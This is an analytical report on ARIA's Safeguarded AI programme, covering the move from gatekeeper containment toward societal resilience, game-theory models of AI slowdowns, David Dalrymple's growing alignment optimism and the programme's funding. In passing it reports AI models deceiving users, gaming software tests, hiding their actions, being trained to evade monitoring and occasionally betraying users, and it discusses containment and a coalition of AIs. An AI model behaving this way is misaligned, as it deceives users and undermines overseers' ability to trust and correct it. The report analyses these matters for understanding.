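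### What the original plan assumed

Dalrymple published an early version of the plan in 2022, under his nickname davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system that would help end the "acute risk period", the years in which badly controlled AI could cause a global catastrophe. The plan needed three things to be true:

- Engineers can build a method for using very powerful AI safely.
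- They can finish it in time.
- Everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous will adopt it or an equivalent.

The 2022 post is mostly about whether the method would work. Dalrymple argued that if one of his technical hypotheses was wrong, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. That argument applies only to AI developed under the plan. If the method came too late, or rivals ignored it, AI developed without it could still cause a catastrophe.

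In 2024 Dalrymple hoped that a convincing demonstration would persuade rivals. The workshops and research visits he planned were much more modest, and he particularly wanted them with countries exempt from ATAS, Britain's security clearance scheme for foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, a group that includes the United States but not China. The programme therefore had a plan for working with allies, but it relied almost entirely on the demonstration to persuade China.

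Both leaders still believe that the method can work. Dalrymple says bluntly that he has given up on finishing it in time and on universal adoption. Ammann is more guarded. She writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", which leaves open whether the problem is the timing, the consensus or both. She refers readers to an interview that ARIA published in November 2025 for more detail, but it is about AI progress and never mentions international agreement. Her thesis also has no section on international collaboration.

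### Resilience instead of consensus

Neither version of the thesis defines resilience. In ordinary use, a resilient society can keep essential services running through attacks and accidents, and can restore them quickly when they fail. A simple formula shows where verified systems might help:

expected loss = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

An agreement to use powerful AI only inside gatekeepers would mainly have reduced the number of attacks, because fewer people would have had AI that could carry them out. Resilience doesn't change that number, but it reduces the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. If cheap AI increases the number of attacks a hundredfold and the damage from each successful attack stays the same, defenders have to cut the chance of success by 99% to keep total losses from rising. Ordinary patching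 is unlikely to achieve that, but proofs could for some kinds of attack.

Verified software would make attacks less likely to succeed. In physical systems, engineers would certify a controller together with its monitor and backup, so that a fault or intrusion would do less damage. Ammann also sees a downside when people are afraid to use good AI. A hospital or grid operator that can't trust an AI system goes without its benefits, including any that would help in an emergency.

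The first thesis already included what Dalrymple called "large-scale civilisational resilience", intended to protect humanity from future rogue AI, but the leading developers were to hold back until those defences were ready. The new plan is for defenders to build them while everyone else continues to deploy AI.

Ammann has kept part of the old argument. One of the three kinds of impact she hopes for is "discursive", which means changing what engineers, regulators and standards bodies around the world think is achievable. In 2024 the programme's whole path to safety depended on changing their minds, but the programme could now succeed without doing so.

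### Too late, even if it works

In 2022 Dalrymple expected the method to be ready in five to ten years, between 2027 and 2032. Many people thought this was wildly optimistic. He recalls that Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, predicted 30 to 60 years. In the mid-2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said the theory was still on schedule, but that the whole method "would need to have been ready now" to prevent dangerous superintelligence.

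So his estimate of the work may have been right, but the deadline moved. Some people had expected this, including a commenter on the 2022 post who would have been surprised if AI had not surpassed humans within five years.

It is less clear how late the method will be. Dalrymple said in the same interview that AI able to transform the world on a catastrophic scale was at least a year away, and the programme's first useful tools are due at the end of 2027. On the most favourable reading, the tools would be only a few months late. But the tools are for building gatekeepers, and someone would still have to model each system, agree on specifications and persuade operators to switch, which would take years even if every government were in favour.

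Dalrymple's doubts are political. He thinks engineers could build containers that a superintelligence could not escape for another 20 or 30 years. If humanity were better at coordinating, he would recommend a pause of about 12 years to improve alignment methods, but he doesn't think anyone can get governments and companies to agree to one.

### China's chip machine

His main evidence is a Chinese project to make the machines that print advanced computer chips. Printing the circuits of the best AI chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML has mastered the technology. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block such sales.

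Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV chipmaking machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine, finished in early 2025, fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when the report appeared that December. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

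The report relies heavily on two anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to questions. It also describes serious obstacles, including the team's struggle to obtain optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, although China can copy a working design and salvage parts from older machines. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) treats the news as progress on the light source, which it calls a difficult first step. Reuters later reported that the EUV machine was still years from production, though China had started to make a less advanced type.

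There is good evidence that the effort is serious and well funded, but not that China will soon have its own supply of top AI chips. Reuters also reported nothing about talks on slowing AI. Dalrymple himself connects the project to those talks. He argues that it "completely ruins game theory" whether or not it succeeds, because China's leaders have enough reason to believe it will.

He didn't spell out his reasoning, but it was probably as follows. As long as America and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, they can cut off anyone who breaks an agreement. If China expects to make its own, that threat is much weaker, and China may prefer to wait until it can bargain from a stronger position. American leaders can also see that a slowdown would give China time to catch up, so they have a reason to use their lead while they still have it.

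This is a good argument against a long slowdown, but it is much weaker against a short one. Even if China met the official target, its prototype would produce its first working chips in 2028, and large-scale production would take longer. A two-year slowdown agreed in 2026 could have relied on the present chip bottleneck throughout. But Dalrymple's plan allowed for restrictions lasting 10 to 15 years, well into the period when China might have its own machines.

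Reuters published its report on the chip project almost three weeks after ARIA announced the end of the machine-learning area, so the report can't have caused that decision. At most, it influenced the changes that followed in 2026.

### The risk of an accident matters more

Dalrymple gave another reason, which matters more in the model he built for the 2024 thesis. He said coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or higher. But he thinks the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024, because alignment has gone better than people feared. Governments now worry less about losing control of their own AI than about a rival secretly breaking an agreement.

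His two-player model shows how much depends on this. A score of 1 means winning the race with ordinary AI and without an accident, and any accident scores 0. If one player wins with ordinary AI, the other keeps only 10% of the value. A player who takes the careful route against a rival who races has a 5% chance of winning. The careful route retains 66% of the value and carries a 0.6% risk of an accident.

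Dalrymple set the accident risk for ordinary AI at 50% because that was the least confident assumption possible, not because evidence pointed to it. The last column below applies his formulas to a risk of 5%, which is also the upper limit he now gives for AI catastrophe from all causes.

| What the players do | Your score at 50% risk | Your score at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the careful route | 0.66 | 0.66 |
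| You race, your rival is careful | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| You are careful, your rival races | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.52 |

At 50% risk, a player whose rival is careful scores 0.66 by being careful too and 0.51 by racing. At 5% risk, being careful still scores 0.66, but racing scores 0.94. Below a risk of about 34%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone is no longer enough to sustain an agreement.

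But even at 5% risk, both players still do better if both are careful (0.66) than if both race (0.52). Dalrymple went further in the interview, saying that some players would be happier racing than if everyone slowed down. In his model, at 5% risk, that holds only if the careful route retains less than about 53% of the value. Under the perception he hoped to create in 2024, it would retain 54%. An agreement would therefore be barely worth having on those terms, but clearly worth having if the wait were shorter.

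The players have nothing to negotiate if they prefer to race whatever happens. But if they would all rather slow down and don't trust one another, they need a way to check and enforce an agreement.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 provided some evidence of which situation the AI companies are in. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, backed the call, as did Elon Musk, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

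People who always preferred racing would have little reason to ask for this. The calls fit better with companies that want a collective slowdown but won't stop alone. They are only modest evidence, because making them commits a company to little, and a company may hope that new rules will hurt its rivals more. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's later proposals "regulatory capture".

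Those proposals were also far smaller than what Dalrymple's plan required. In November Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, along with outside testing and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks, at some cost to the company. But the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

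Governments have done less. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies, which the law firm Arnold & Porter calls a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six American companies have since agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. That should make it easier to see what the companies are doing, but the arrangement is domestic, and neither auditors nor safety teams limit how fast anyone develops AI.

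None of these steps would restrict powerful AI to systems with mathematical guarantees, and none binds China. Ammann's forecast about gatekeepers therefore still looks right. Dalrymple's statement that the race was "past the point of no return" looks too strong, since the people running it have started to ask for limits. He did say that a big warning shot could change things if it was clearly different from misuse.

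### Agreements against misuse

Dalrymple does expect that the United States and China could agree to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public. He suggested two forms of agreement. The stricter one would allow only vetted organisations to use models at or above the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The one he prefers would allow anyone to use such models, but only through a service that filters out dangerous requests, and developers would stop publishing the models' weights.

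The incentives are better because both governments could keep developing AI for their armed forces and economies, and neither wants terrorists to have it. Compliance is also easier to check. Anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, whereas a government can hide training in a data centre under a mountain, as Dalrymple pointed out when discussing military AI.

Companies that publish their models' weights do so partly to win users, so a ban would hurt them more than companies that already keep their models private. Filters also sometimes fail, and this kind of agreement would not address accidents or what governments do with their own models.

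However, it could restore the purpose the gatekeeper lost when companies began selling powerful AI to everyone. If the two governments ended that open access, a service that released only verified outputs would again offer vetted users something they could not safely get elsewhere. Ammann's thesis doesn't discuss this possibility.

### A coalition of AIs

Dalrymple now puts more hope in AI systems than in governments. He expects rogue AI, but he also expects large numbers of aligned AIs because he believes current training tends to produce good values. The aligned ones could form a coalition to defend against the rogues, "but only if they can actually prove things to each other". He described much of the programme's present work as building tools for this purpose.

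ARIA does not say this. It describes the goal as using AI agents to model and verify critical systems, "radically boosting societal resilience". In Ammann's thesis, small teams of people direct the agents and audit their work, and the thesis includes no coalition. ARIA's plan can use AI that nobody fully trusts, whereas Dalrymple's needs a large supply of AI that is actually good.

The members of Dalrymple's coalition would be the companies and individuals who buy computing power, rather than AI developers. They would enter their agents because it was profitable. The agents would mostly make business software for sale, but would spend some time on public goods such as verified operating systems for phones and computers. A council would set common rules. Dalrymple thinks it should have between five and 31 centres of power, enough to prevent a dictatorship but few enough to reach decisions.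 He took those numbers from an analysis he did several years ago and never wrote up.

The host, Nathan Labenz, asked what would happen if an agent occasionally betrayed its users. Dalrymple replied that if 20 AIs work together and each has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect. He is right if the failures are independent, because the chance of 11 or more defecting on the same day is then about one in 10²⁸. But copies of one model share its flaws. If a single flaw has a one in 1,000 chance each day of making all 20 defect together, the chance of that happening within a year is about 31%.

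Dalrymple knows this and wants the council to include models from different companies. He also thinks that copies of one model with different standing instructions would probably be varied enough. That is much harder to believe, because instructions can change how a model behaves but don't remove a flaw that training has built into it.

It is also unclear how the proofs would keep rogue AIs out of the coalition. The checker accepts any valid proof, whoever wrote it, and a rogue AI could supply them for its own software too. Proofs would let AIs exchange code safely without trusting one another, but the coalition would need other evidence to tell which AIs had good intentions.

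No one knows how the coalition would start, either. Dalrymple called this "a bit of a gap" in his strategy and suggested that the coalition might form by chance, as many people try different things. He thought it would probably be a year or two before the coalition could defend against people misusing openly available models. Meanwhile, he expected such models to significantly increase the damage from cyberattacks.

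### What resilience cannot replace

An agreement on gatekeepers would have stopped people from deploying unsafe AI, whereas resilience only limits the harm it does. This difference is greatest for attacks that are hard to defend against. Dalrymple considers cyberattacks uniquely defensible and biological attacks harder to stop. Against biological attacks, he would rely on physical barriers, such as protective equipment and buildings with raised air pressure to keep contaminated air out. Billions of people would need such barriers, which proofs can't provide.

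Resilience is also likely to be uneven. Unlike a rule that binds every developer, a verified component protects only people who depend on a system where someone has installed it. Rich countries and large companies will probably get most of the early benefit, even though ARIA's tools will be free.

The new aim also lacks a clear end point. In 2024 Dalrymple gave figures for how long developers could be asked to wait and how much they had to earn in the meantime, but Ammann gives none for how resilient a society has to be before powerful AI is safe to deploy. Better defences could even encourage developers to take more risks, because accidents would do less damage.

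Even so, resilience has one large practical advantage: it can be pursued without anyone else's agreement. A verified operating system is useful to its owner even if no one else adopts it, whereas an international agreement may fail completely if it leaves out one major developer. This is a strong reason for a £59 million programme to prefer resilience when it has no power to negotiate treaties and little more than a year left to run.

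The same tools could still be useful if governments changed their minds. Countries that want to slow down but don't trust one another need ways to check on each other, and zero-knowledge proofs might let them do so without exposing secrets. Ammann has worked on hardware guarantees and on safety claims between parties who don't trust each other. But checking an AI developer would mean proving facts about its chips and training runs, which is not the purpose of the cybersecurity projects ARIA now funds.

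## Did a new view of alignment drive the changes?

David Dalrymple became much more optimistic about AI alignment in 2025, months before he stopped the machine-learning competition. Alignment means making an AI system reliably act on the values or intentions that people mean it to have. He had once thought this so hard that the safest course was to contain powerful AI and check everything it produced. There is little evidence that he changed the programme because he no longer thought containment was necessary. ARIA never gave his new view as a reason for the changes, and the programme still assumes that nobody can fully trust AI. His new view probably influenced what he wanted the tools for, and perhaps what he chose to do next.

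### From optimism to fear and back

*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, 2026) is a dialogue between Dalrymple and a pseudonymous interviewer. In it, Dalrymple recalls first reading about superhuman AI in 1999, when he was eight, in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He concluded that extremely intelligent machines would also be extremely wise, and believed this for well over a decade. Around 2012 he commented on LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers debate, that he wasn't worried about AI risk.

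Programs that play the board game Go changed Dalrymple's mind. DeepMind's AlphaGo had learned from a huge collection of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any and became the better player. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this was "a huge negative update", because it suggested that an AI could acquire destructive abilities in the same way, without absorbing any human values. In the dialogue with Vals, he dates the change slightly earlier, to AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

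He then spent a few years on alignment, partly as a researcher in Oxford's philosophy faculty. He was drawn to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and he saw wisdom as the ability to perceive such truths. But he couldn't turn wisdom into a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. So he went back to formal methods and containment, which led to his 2022 plan and then to ARIA.

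Whenever a new language model came out, he questioned it to find out whether it was becoming wise. From GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, his answer was no. The first models to impress him were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from the spring of 2025. Gemini seemed to help him with the questions he had given up on at Oxford. He considers every major model since then a further improvement, except Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

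His estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe fell from 70-something per cent in 2022 to 5–8% in January 2026 and under 5% by July. He divides the remaining risk into five dangers of about one percentage point each: a biological attack, a military first strike, a war between two strong but violent coalitions, competition for land between solar farms and food production, and the possibility that he is wrong about AI tending towards wisdom.

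One per cent is a very small allowance for the chance that Dalrymple is wrong. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that he was wrong, and a one in three chance that the mistake would be catastrophic, would put the risk from this mistake alone at 10%. Dalrymple still calls humanity's present course "a little bit reckless". If he could set policy for everyone, he would choose a 12-year pause, which would be long enough to reduce the risk to about 2%.

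### What he thinks the models have learned

Dalrymple set out his new position in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a written exchange with Alfour. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it reflects how the world is. Dalrymple thinks good is such a concept. He argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best models stopped merely mirroring human values and began to understand what good is.

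He doesn't think they always act on it. In the dialogue with Vals, he distinguishes between a model learning the concept, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone is trying to corrupt the model. With Alfour, he gives the example of a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. This student's mistakes differ from those of a student who never understood, and practice is more likely to fix them.

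He cares more about the direction in which models are heading than about how good they are now. He believes that today's models are in the right "basin", meaning that they would probably get better if they kept reflecting and improving themselves. By January 2026 he thought the benefits of letting AI improve itself outweighed the risks, though a year earlier he had thought the opposite.

This assumes that there are values on which advanced minds would converge and that people would like them. Dalrymple says his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about superhuman AI, is over moral realism. Yudkowsky thinks a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal. Dalrymple expects advanced minds to converge on cooperation and pluralism because he thinks these are the best strategy for dealing with other minds. A commenter on his dialogue with Vals called the theory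 "only a promissory note" and asked whether the values such minds agreed on would be compatible with human flourishing in the near term. Dalrymple has not yet published a full answer.

### How training might make a model good

Dalrymple's explanation of how models got into the basin relies on research into emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code, such as praising Hitler when asked about its favourite politician. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training on one kind of bad behaviour moves a model towards the others. He expects training on good behaviour to do the reverse.

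A model's character would then be roughly a weighted sum over all its training:

character ≈ w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

Each *g* is how good or bad one part of the training is, and each *w* is how strongly that part shapes the finished model. Dalrymple thinks human writing, which dominates the first stage, is slightly good on average. Some companies then have a capable AI judge the model's answers against written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution for Claude, and this raises the sum. Rewarding a model for passing software tests lowers it, because the model can also pass by cheating. Dalrymple blames too many such rewards for o3, which he calls "a pathological liar". He thinks competition will correct the balance, because misaligned products don't sell.

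The experiment with insecure code is good evidence that models have a general concept of good and bad behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that they will reliably behave well, since training on a modest amount of insecure code was enough to make one behave badly more generally.

Dalrymple's defence of Claude is also in tension with his theory. He expects a model's behaviours to be entangled, so that misalignment will be visible, as it was in o3. But when Alfour complained that Claude is very deceptive, in conversation as well as in coding, Dalrymple replied that it was least reliable in coding, partly because its training had taught it to associate coding with amorality. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked him why Claude is ruthless in a simulated business where OpenAI's models play fair. Dalrymple guessed that Anthropic tells Claude during some of its training that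 it is in a test and that breaking the rules is helpful, and that Claude therefore learns to treat tests as games.

He may be right both times. But if a model can be kind in conversation and dishonest in code or simulations, a pleasant conversation is much weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Evidence that he cannot pass on

His main evidence is nevertheless his conversations with language models. He describes it as "radically empirical", an experience that convinced him but that he can't pass on to anyone else, and he told listeners not to change their minds just because he was convinced. He also has no test that could replace it. He told Alfour that Anthropic's own misalignment score is an unreliable measure of the quality he has in mind, and that question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture it at all. He says people who have spent more than 1,000 hours with language models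 can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours.

He recommends that others try this themselves, using a service that costs about $50 and lets them write a model's standing instructions. They ask the model what it would like the instructions to include, revise them together and repeat. This can't settle the question, though it may well be interesting. A model that understood goodness and one that was very good at pleasing thoughtful people would both make a good impression. Labenz had Claude Fable 5 write the episode's introduction, which raises the same objection, that the model's agreement with Dalrymple is what his theory predicts but also what one would expect from a model that reflects whatever people find wise.

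Dalrymple has trusted an impression like this before and been right. He told Alfour that he had sensed an acceleration in AI capabilities in 2024, before anyone could measure it, and Epoch AI later found one that began around April of that year. But goodness is much harder to measure than capabilities. His clearest prediction about morality is that AI will have largely dissolved the classic moral dilemmas by 2032, five years after the programme ends.

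### Alfour's objections

Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects to help people coordinate on slowing AI, doesn't believe that any human or machine has found a natural abstraction of good. If morality were like calculus, Alfour would expect whole classes of moral problems to have accepted solutions by now, but people still disagree about abortion, prisons and how to bring up children. Dalrymple replied that mathematicians found the area of a circle many centuries before they had a formal definition of the integral. He counts the rule of law and the rights to life and property as similar early results. Physicists also disagree about how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, but hardly anyone concludes from this that there are no laws of physics.

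That is a fair defence of the possibility of moral truth, but it does not show that language models have found any. Alfour's evidence on this point was that models regularly lied to Alfour, who thought a million copies of Claude would go on lying. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users. He blamed their training in coding and the hostile tone of many standing instructions, which are full of capital letters and threats about critical errors.

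Alfour also objected that a strong sense of right and wrong is a poor guide to how someone will use power, because most decent people would make terrible dictators and societies rely on institutions more than on anyone's character. Dalrymple accepted that a single all-powerful AI would be bad but didn't expect one, because companies run millions of copies of each model and no copy has much advantage over the others. This answers the worry about a dictator, but the copies share a character, so they could all make the same mistake.

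They also disagreed about mental health care, where Dalrymple expects some language models to be widely recognised as safe and effective within a few years. They agreed about critical tasks. Dalrymple said that models still made too many mistakes for such tasks and that he certainly wouldn't use them in critical systems without formal verification. The programme he was running therefore still had a practical case, despite his optimism about the models' values.

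### Can long conversations distort judgement?

Alfour worried most about Dalrymple's method. Alfour argued that people change in response to whatever they spend time with, and that the brain has almost no defence against this. In Alfour's view, someone who talks to a model for 1,000 hours comes to share its associations and tastes, then uses them to judge the model. Dalrymple conceded much of this, saying he would have stayed away from language models if his only concern had been to protect his own judgement. He also wants some people to avoid them altogether as a precaution. In the comments below the *Dialogue*, he says he took a week's break from models in late 2024 and another in the second quarter of 2025, and talked to other people before deciding whether to go on.

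Dalrymple advised others to insist on honesty and learn to spot increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour called this harmful because a user who objects to every lie they notice may end up with a model whose lies they no longer notice. Seeing no deception would then be a sign of failure. Dalrymple replied that he still came across subtle deceptions every day. That makes it less likely that the models have fooled him completely, but it also means he is inferring good character from systems that he catches deceiving him.

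The dialogue caused some alarm on LessWrong. Vendrov wrote in *ivan vendrov's shortform* (2026) that either the models had fooled one of the people who best understood the danger, or that person was right and technical alignment was basically solved.

Other commenters found this too stark. One thought the most likely explanation was ordinary overconfidence. In this commenter's view, conversations with models are some evidence that they will stay aligned, but Dalrymple had made too much of it. Another suggested that some people are a little too ready to trust anyone who seems nice, and after enough time with Claude can no longer imagine it betraying them. A more sympathetic reader thought he was claiming only that AI had a better starting point than people had feared. One also warned that future systems may not keep the properties of present ones, just as the later evolution of the prefrontal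 cortex changed what animals could want and do.

Overconfidence seems the best explanation. It fits the limits he admits in his evidence, and it doesn't assume that the models tried to deceive him.

### Will competition keep models honest?

Dalrymple expects the market to weed out misaligned models, but Labenz pointed out that customers don't always want honesty. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate wouldn't want it to admit that they have no other offers. Companies could therefore end up training models in competitive settings that reward deception. Dalrymple replied that companies shouldn't train them this way, because agents will be so productive that they can bargain honestly and still do well. That is reasonable advice, but a company has little commercial reason to follow it if its rivals' agents get better deals.

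This partly fits Dalrymple's theory. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the kind of training he distrusts, and it was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. Dalrymple wants AI to make its own moral judgements and refuse to do harm, but he also wants it to be honest, and GPT-6 Astra hid what it was doing.

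By his account, even the faults he could see came back. He says the industry learned from o3 not to reward models too much for passing tests, but he blames the same kind of training for the setbacks in Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. He thinks Claude Fable 5 is back on track. If his impressions of all three models are right, they suggest that companies do correct such mistakes.

Labenz also described a less hopeful trend, in which companies reduce one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or blackmail, only to find a more sophisticated kind. If that continued for two years, he said, an AI might do three months' work from a single prompt, with perhaps a one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 chance of actively trying to betray its user. Dalrymple, though optimistic, accepted the forecast. It worried him less because he expects AIs to work in groups that can outvote a member that turns on people.

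### Does the order of events fit?

The dates allow his change of mind to have been a cause, since it began about six months before he stopped the competition.

| Date | Dalrymple's view of alignment | The programme |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 begin to change his mind | The first phase of the machine-learning competition opens and closes |
| 25 June 2025 | | The £18 million second phase opens |
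| Late September 2025 (probable) | | He and his colleagues stop the competition |
| 28 November 2025 | | ARIA announces the change and gives AI capabilities as the reason |
| January 2026 | He puts the risk at 5–8% in the dialogue with Vals | |
| Early 2026 | | Applications move to cybersecurity and Ammann becomes director |
| 1 April 2026 | He announces "Alignment with Awakening", his new approach | |
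| May 2026 | | Ammann publishes the new thesis |
| July 2026 | He puts the risk below 5% | |

However, ARIA opened the second phase after both models that first impressed him had come out. Even if his new view eventually made the machine-learning area seem pointless, it had not done so by late June.

In the November interview with ARIA, he talked about what models could do and never claimed that they had become more trustworthy. He may have left out a controversial reason, but the reason he gave was sufficient. Ant Rowstron and Ilan Gur, who agreed to stop the competition, didn't need to believe anything about machine wisdom to accept that general models would soon write good proofs.

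One of his arguments in that interview conflicts with his later view. He hoped that AI companies would use ARIA's proof tools to train their models, because a proof checker is hard to cheat. Rewarding a model for passing an automatic check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In January 2026 he wanted to combine RLVR with judgements by a wise AI, but by July his advice was "do not do RLVR". He allowed that proofs in Lean might be an exception, but expected more capable models to find ways round even those. He probably would not have presented this kind of training as a benefit if his present theory of alignment had been behind the November decision.

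### What his new view did affect

In January he told Vals that the world needed aligned superintelligence as soon as possible to build defences against AI attacks, for example by rewriting all critical software with proofs. His list of the best ways to reduce the risk included tools that Claude Opus 4.5 could already use and that large fleets of agents would later use to build verified hardware and software. He added, "This is the direction I'm taking my ARIA programme", so he connected his optimism with the programme's new direction while he was still directing it.

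But the connection is weak. Verified software is also a sensible defence for someone who thinks alignment is going badly, and he had proposed the verified firewall in November without mentioning good AI. His optimism gave him another reason to want the tools, which he now hoped a coalition of aligned AIs would use.

This view of alignment also made the programme's reliance on commercial models easier to accept. Someone who thinks Claude has good intentions will worry less about what it might leave out of a specification.

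He gave alignment as a direct reason for only one of the changes, the loss of hope for an international slowdown. In January he attributed that loss to openly available models, China's progress in making chips, and weaker political interest since the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where he had spoken strongly in favour of international governance. By July he had added that governments had less to fear from their own AI because alignment was going well.

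He remained cautious in public. In the same month as the dialogues, he told the Guardian that nobody could assume AI systems were reliable. This is compatible with his new view, because he wants AI to be trusted to mean well "without being trusted to 'not make mistakes'". But it is evidence against the idea that he was dismantling a safety programme because he thought the problem had gone away.

The link with his own career is more plausible. Over the previous year he had done a lot of work outside ARIA on how standing instructions shape a model's character, and he announced Alignment with Awakening in the same thread as his departure. But ARIA describes the change of director as part of its system of fixed terms, and he had nearly completed the usual three years. His new interest may therefore explain what he did next but not why he stepped down.

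Ammann has not adopted Dalrymple's view in the new thesis. She assumes that AI can speed up formal methods "without needing to be blindly trusted", and lists as an open question whether the programme should expect frontier models to "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". She plans to monitor whether alignment methods still work as AI becomes more capable or changes in kind. Dalrymple now thinks that steerability is the wrong goal, because a wise AI should be free to refuse. If he is wrong about how wise the models are, Ammann's proof checker will work just as well, but the people auditing specifications will have to be much more suspicious of the AI helping them.

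## Did practical setbacks play a part?

Practical setbacks may have played a small part in the end of the machine-learning area. ARIA tried unusually hard to attract strong teams for its £18 million award, yet David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, still expected to reject every applicant. But ARIA's next steps fit better with his own explanation, that the work had lost its value. There is little sign that setbacks caused the other changes.

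### Weak bids or an outdated task?

Dalrymple said ARIA expected to choose nobody because general AI models would soon have many of the skills it wanted to pay for. When a funder expects to choose nobody, the applications have often been poor. Dalrymple's explanation is more comfortable for ARIA because it reflects badly on neither the applicants nor the agency, so it is worth checking against the agency's behaviour.

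If weak bids were the problem, ARIA should have looked for better ones and, if that failed, tried again or eased its terms. DARPA, on which ARIA is modelled, offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could cross part of the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle got much further than seven miles. DARPA still wanted the technology, so it doubled the prize and held the race again the next year, when five vehicles finished. If instead the task had lost its value, ARIA should have stopped, however good the bids were, and spent the money on something else.

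ARIA did look for better bids. Before the competition opened, it asked interested people to come forward and offered introductions to those who needed a team. In the summer of 2025, it accepted late first-phase proposals until 17 August, three and a half months after the original deadline. These could be three pages long instead of four. Late applicants could not get a first-phase grant, but the successful ones would meet the programme's staff and its scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, to discuss their plans for the £18 million. ARIA said it wanted the award to be as accessible as possible to strong teams. It would have had less reason to take these steps if it already had several excellent candidates.

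Good candidates may well have been scarce. Few existing organisations could have met all of ARIA's conditions on governance, security and outside funding, and a new one would have had only months to prepare.

The late round also weakens one objection to the weak-bids explanation, which is that Dalrymple lost hope before he could have seen all the final bids. He had access to the first-phase proposals, and his team had invited late applicants to talks, so he probably had a fair idea of who would apply. If those talks went badly in late August or September, they would have come just before he changed his mind. Neither he nor ARIA has described the talks.

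Later events suggest otherwise. ARIA chose to put the £18 million into tools rather than rerun the competition, relax the conditions or divide the money into smaller machine-learning grants. In early 2026 it also dropped the second round of applications projects before inviting any proposals, so weak bids can't explain that decision. Later that year it found eight cybersecurity projects to fund, one more than its planned maximum, so it could still attract good teams for work it wanted.

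The two readings can also both be true. A funder should back a team only if

q × v > c

where *q* is the chance that the team succeeds, *v* is what success would add to the skills general models will have anyway, and *c* is the value of the best other use of the money. Suppose *c* is 18 and *v* is 60. A team then needs a better than 30% chance of success. If general models improve so much that *v* falls to 20, the same team needs a better than 90% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how a team that was good enough in April could have been too weak by September without getting any worse. They also show why Dalrymple could think that no winner was likely, but not certain. An outstanding team might still have cleared the higher bar.

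### Who took part in the first phase?

In its call for the second phase, ARIA reported that it had funded "a handful" of teams in the first. Its page about the programme's funding lists the leaders of all 22 theory projects but doesn't name these teams. Secondary sources list three recipients: Conjecture, Recursive Safeguarding and the Manufacturing Technology Centre.

If the list is right, it gives some support to the view that the bids were weak. Conjecture is a private AI company, so it would have had to set up a separate non-profit to win. The Manufacturing Technology Centre helps industry adopt new production methods. None of the three is a leading developer of frontier models, the kind of partner ARIA had hoped for. But the list may be incomplete, and teams without a first-phase grant could also compete for the main award.

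No applicant seems to have published a proposal or an account of the cancellation, so it is impossible to tell whether the applicants had good ideas that ARIA no longer needed.

In February 2026, some four months after stopping the competition, ARIA gave £186,017 to Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training, according to ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March. The grant comes under Safeguarded AI and shows that the programme still paid for some work by machine-learning researchers. Although it is about the size of a first-phase award, it does not show that Timaeus had been a candidate in the competition.

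### Where did the money go?

The programme's budget is still £59 million. ARIA has announced these sums for its main parts:

| Part of the programme | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory for the toolkit | £3.5 million | First call, 2024 |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2 million | Original offer |
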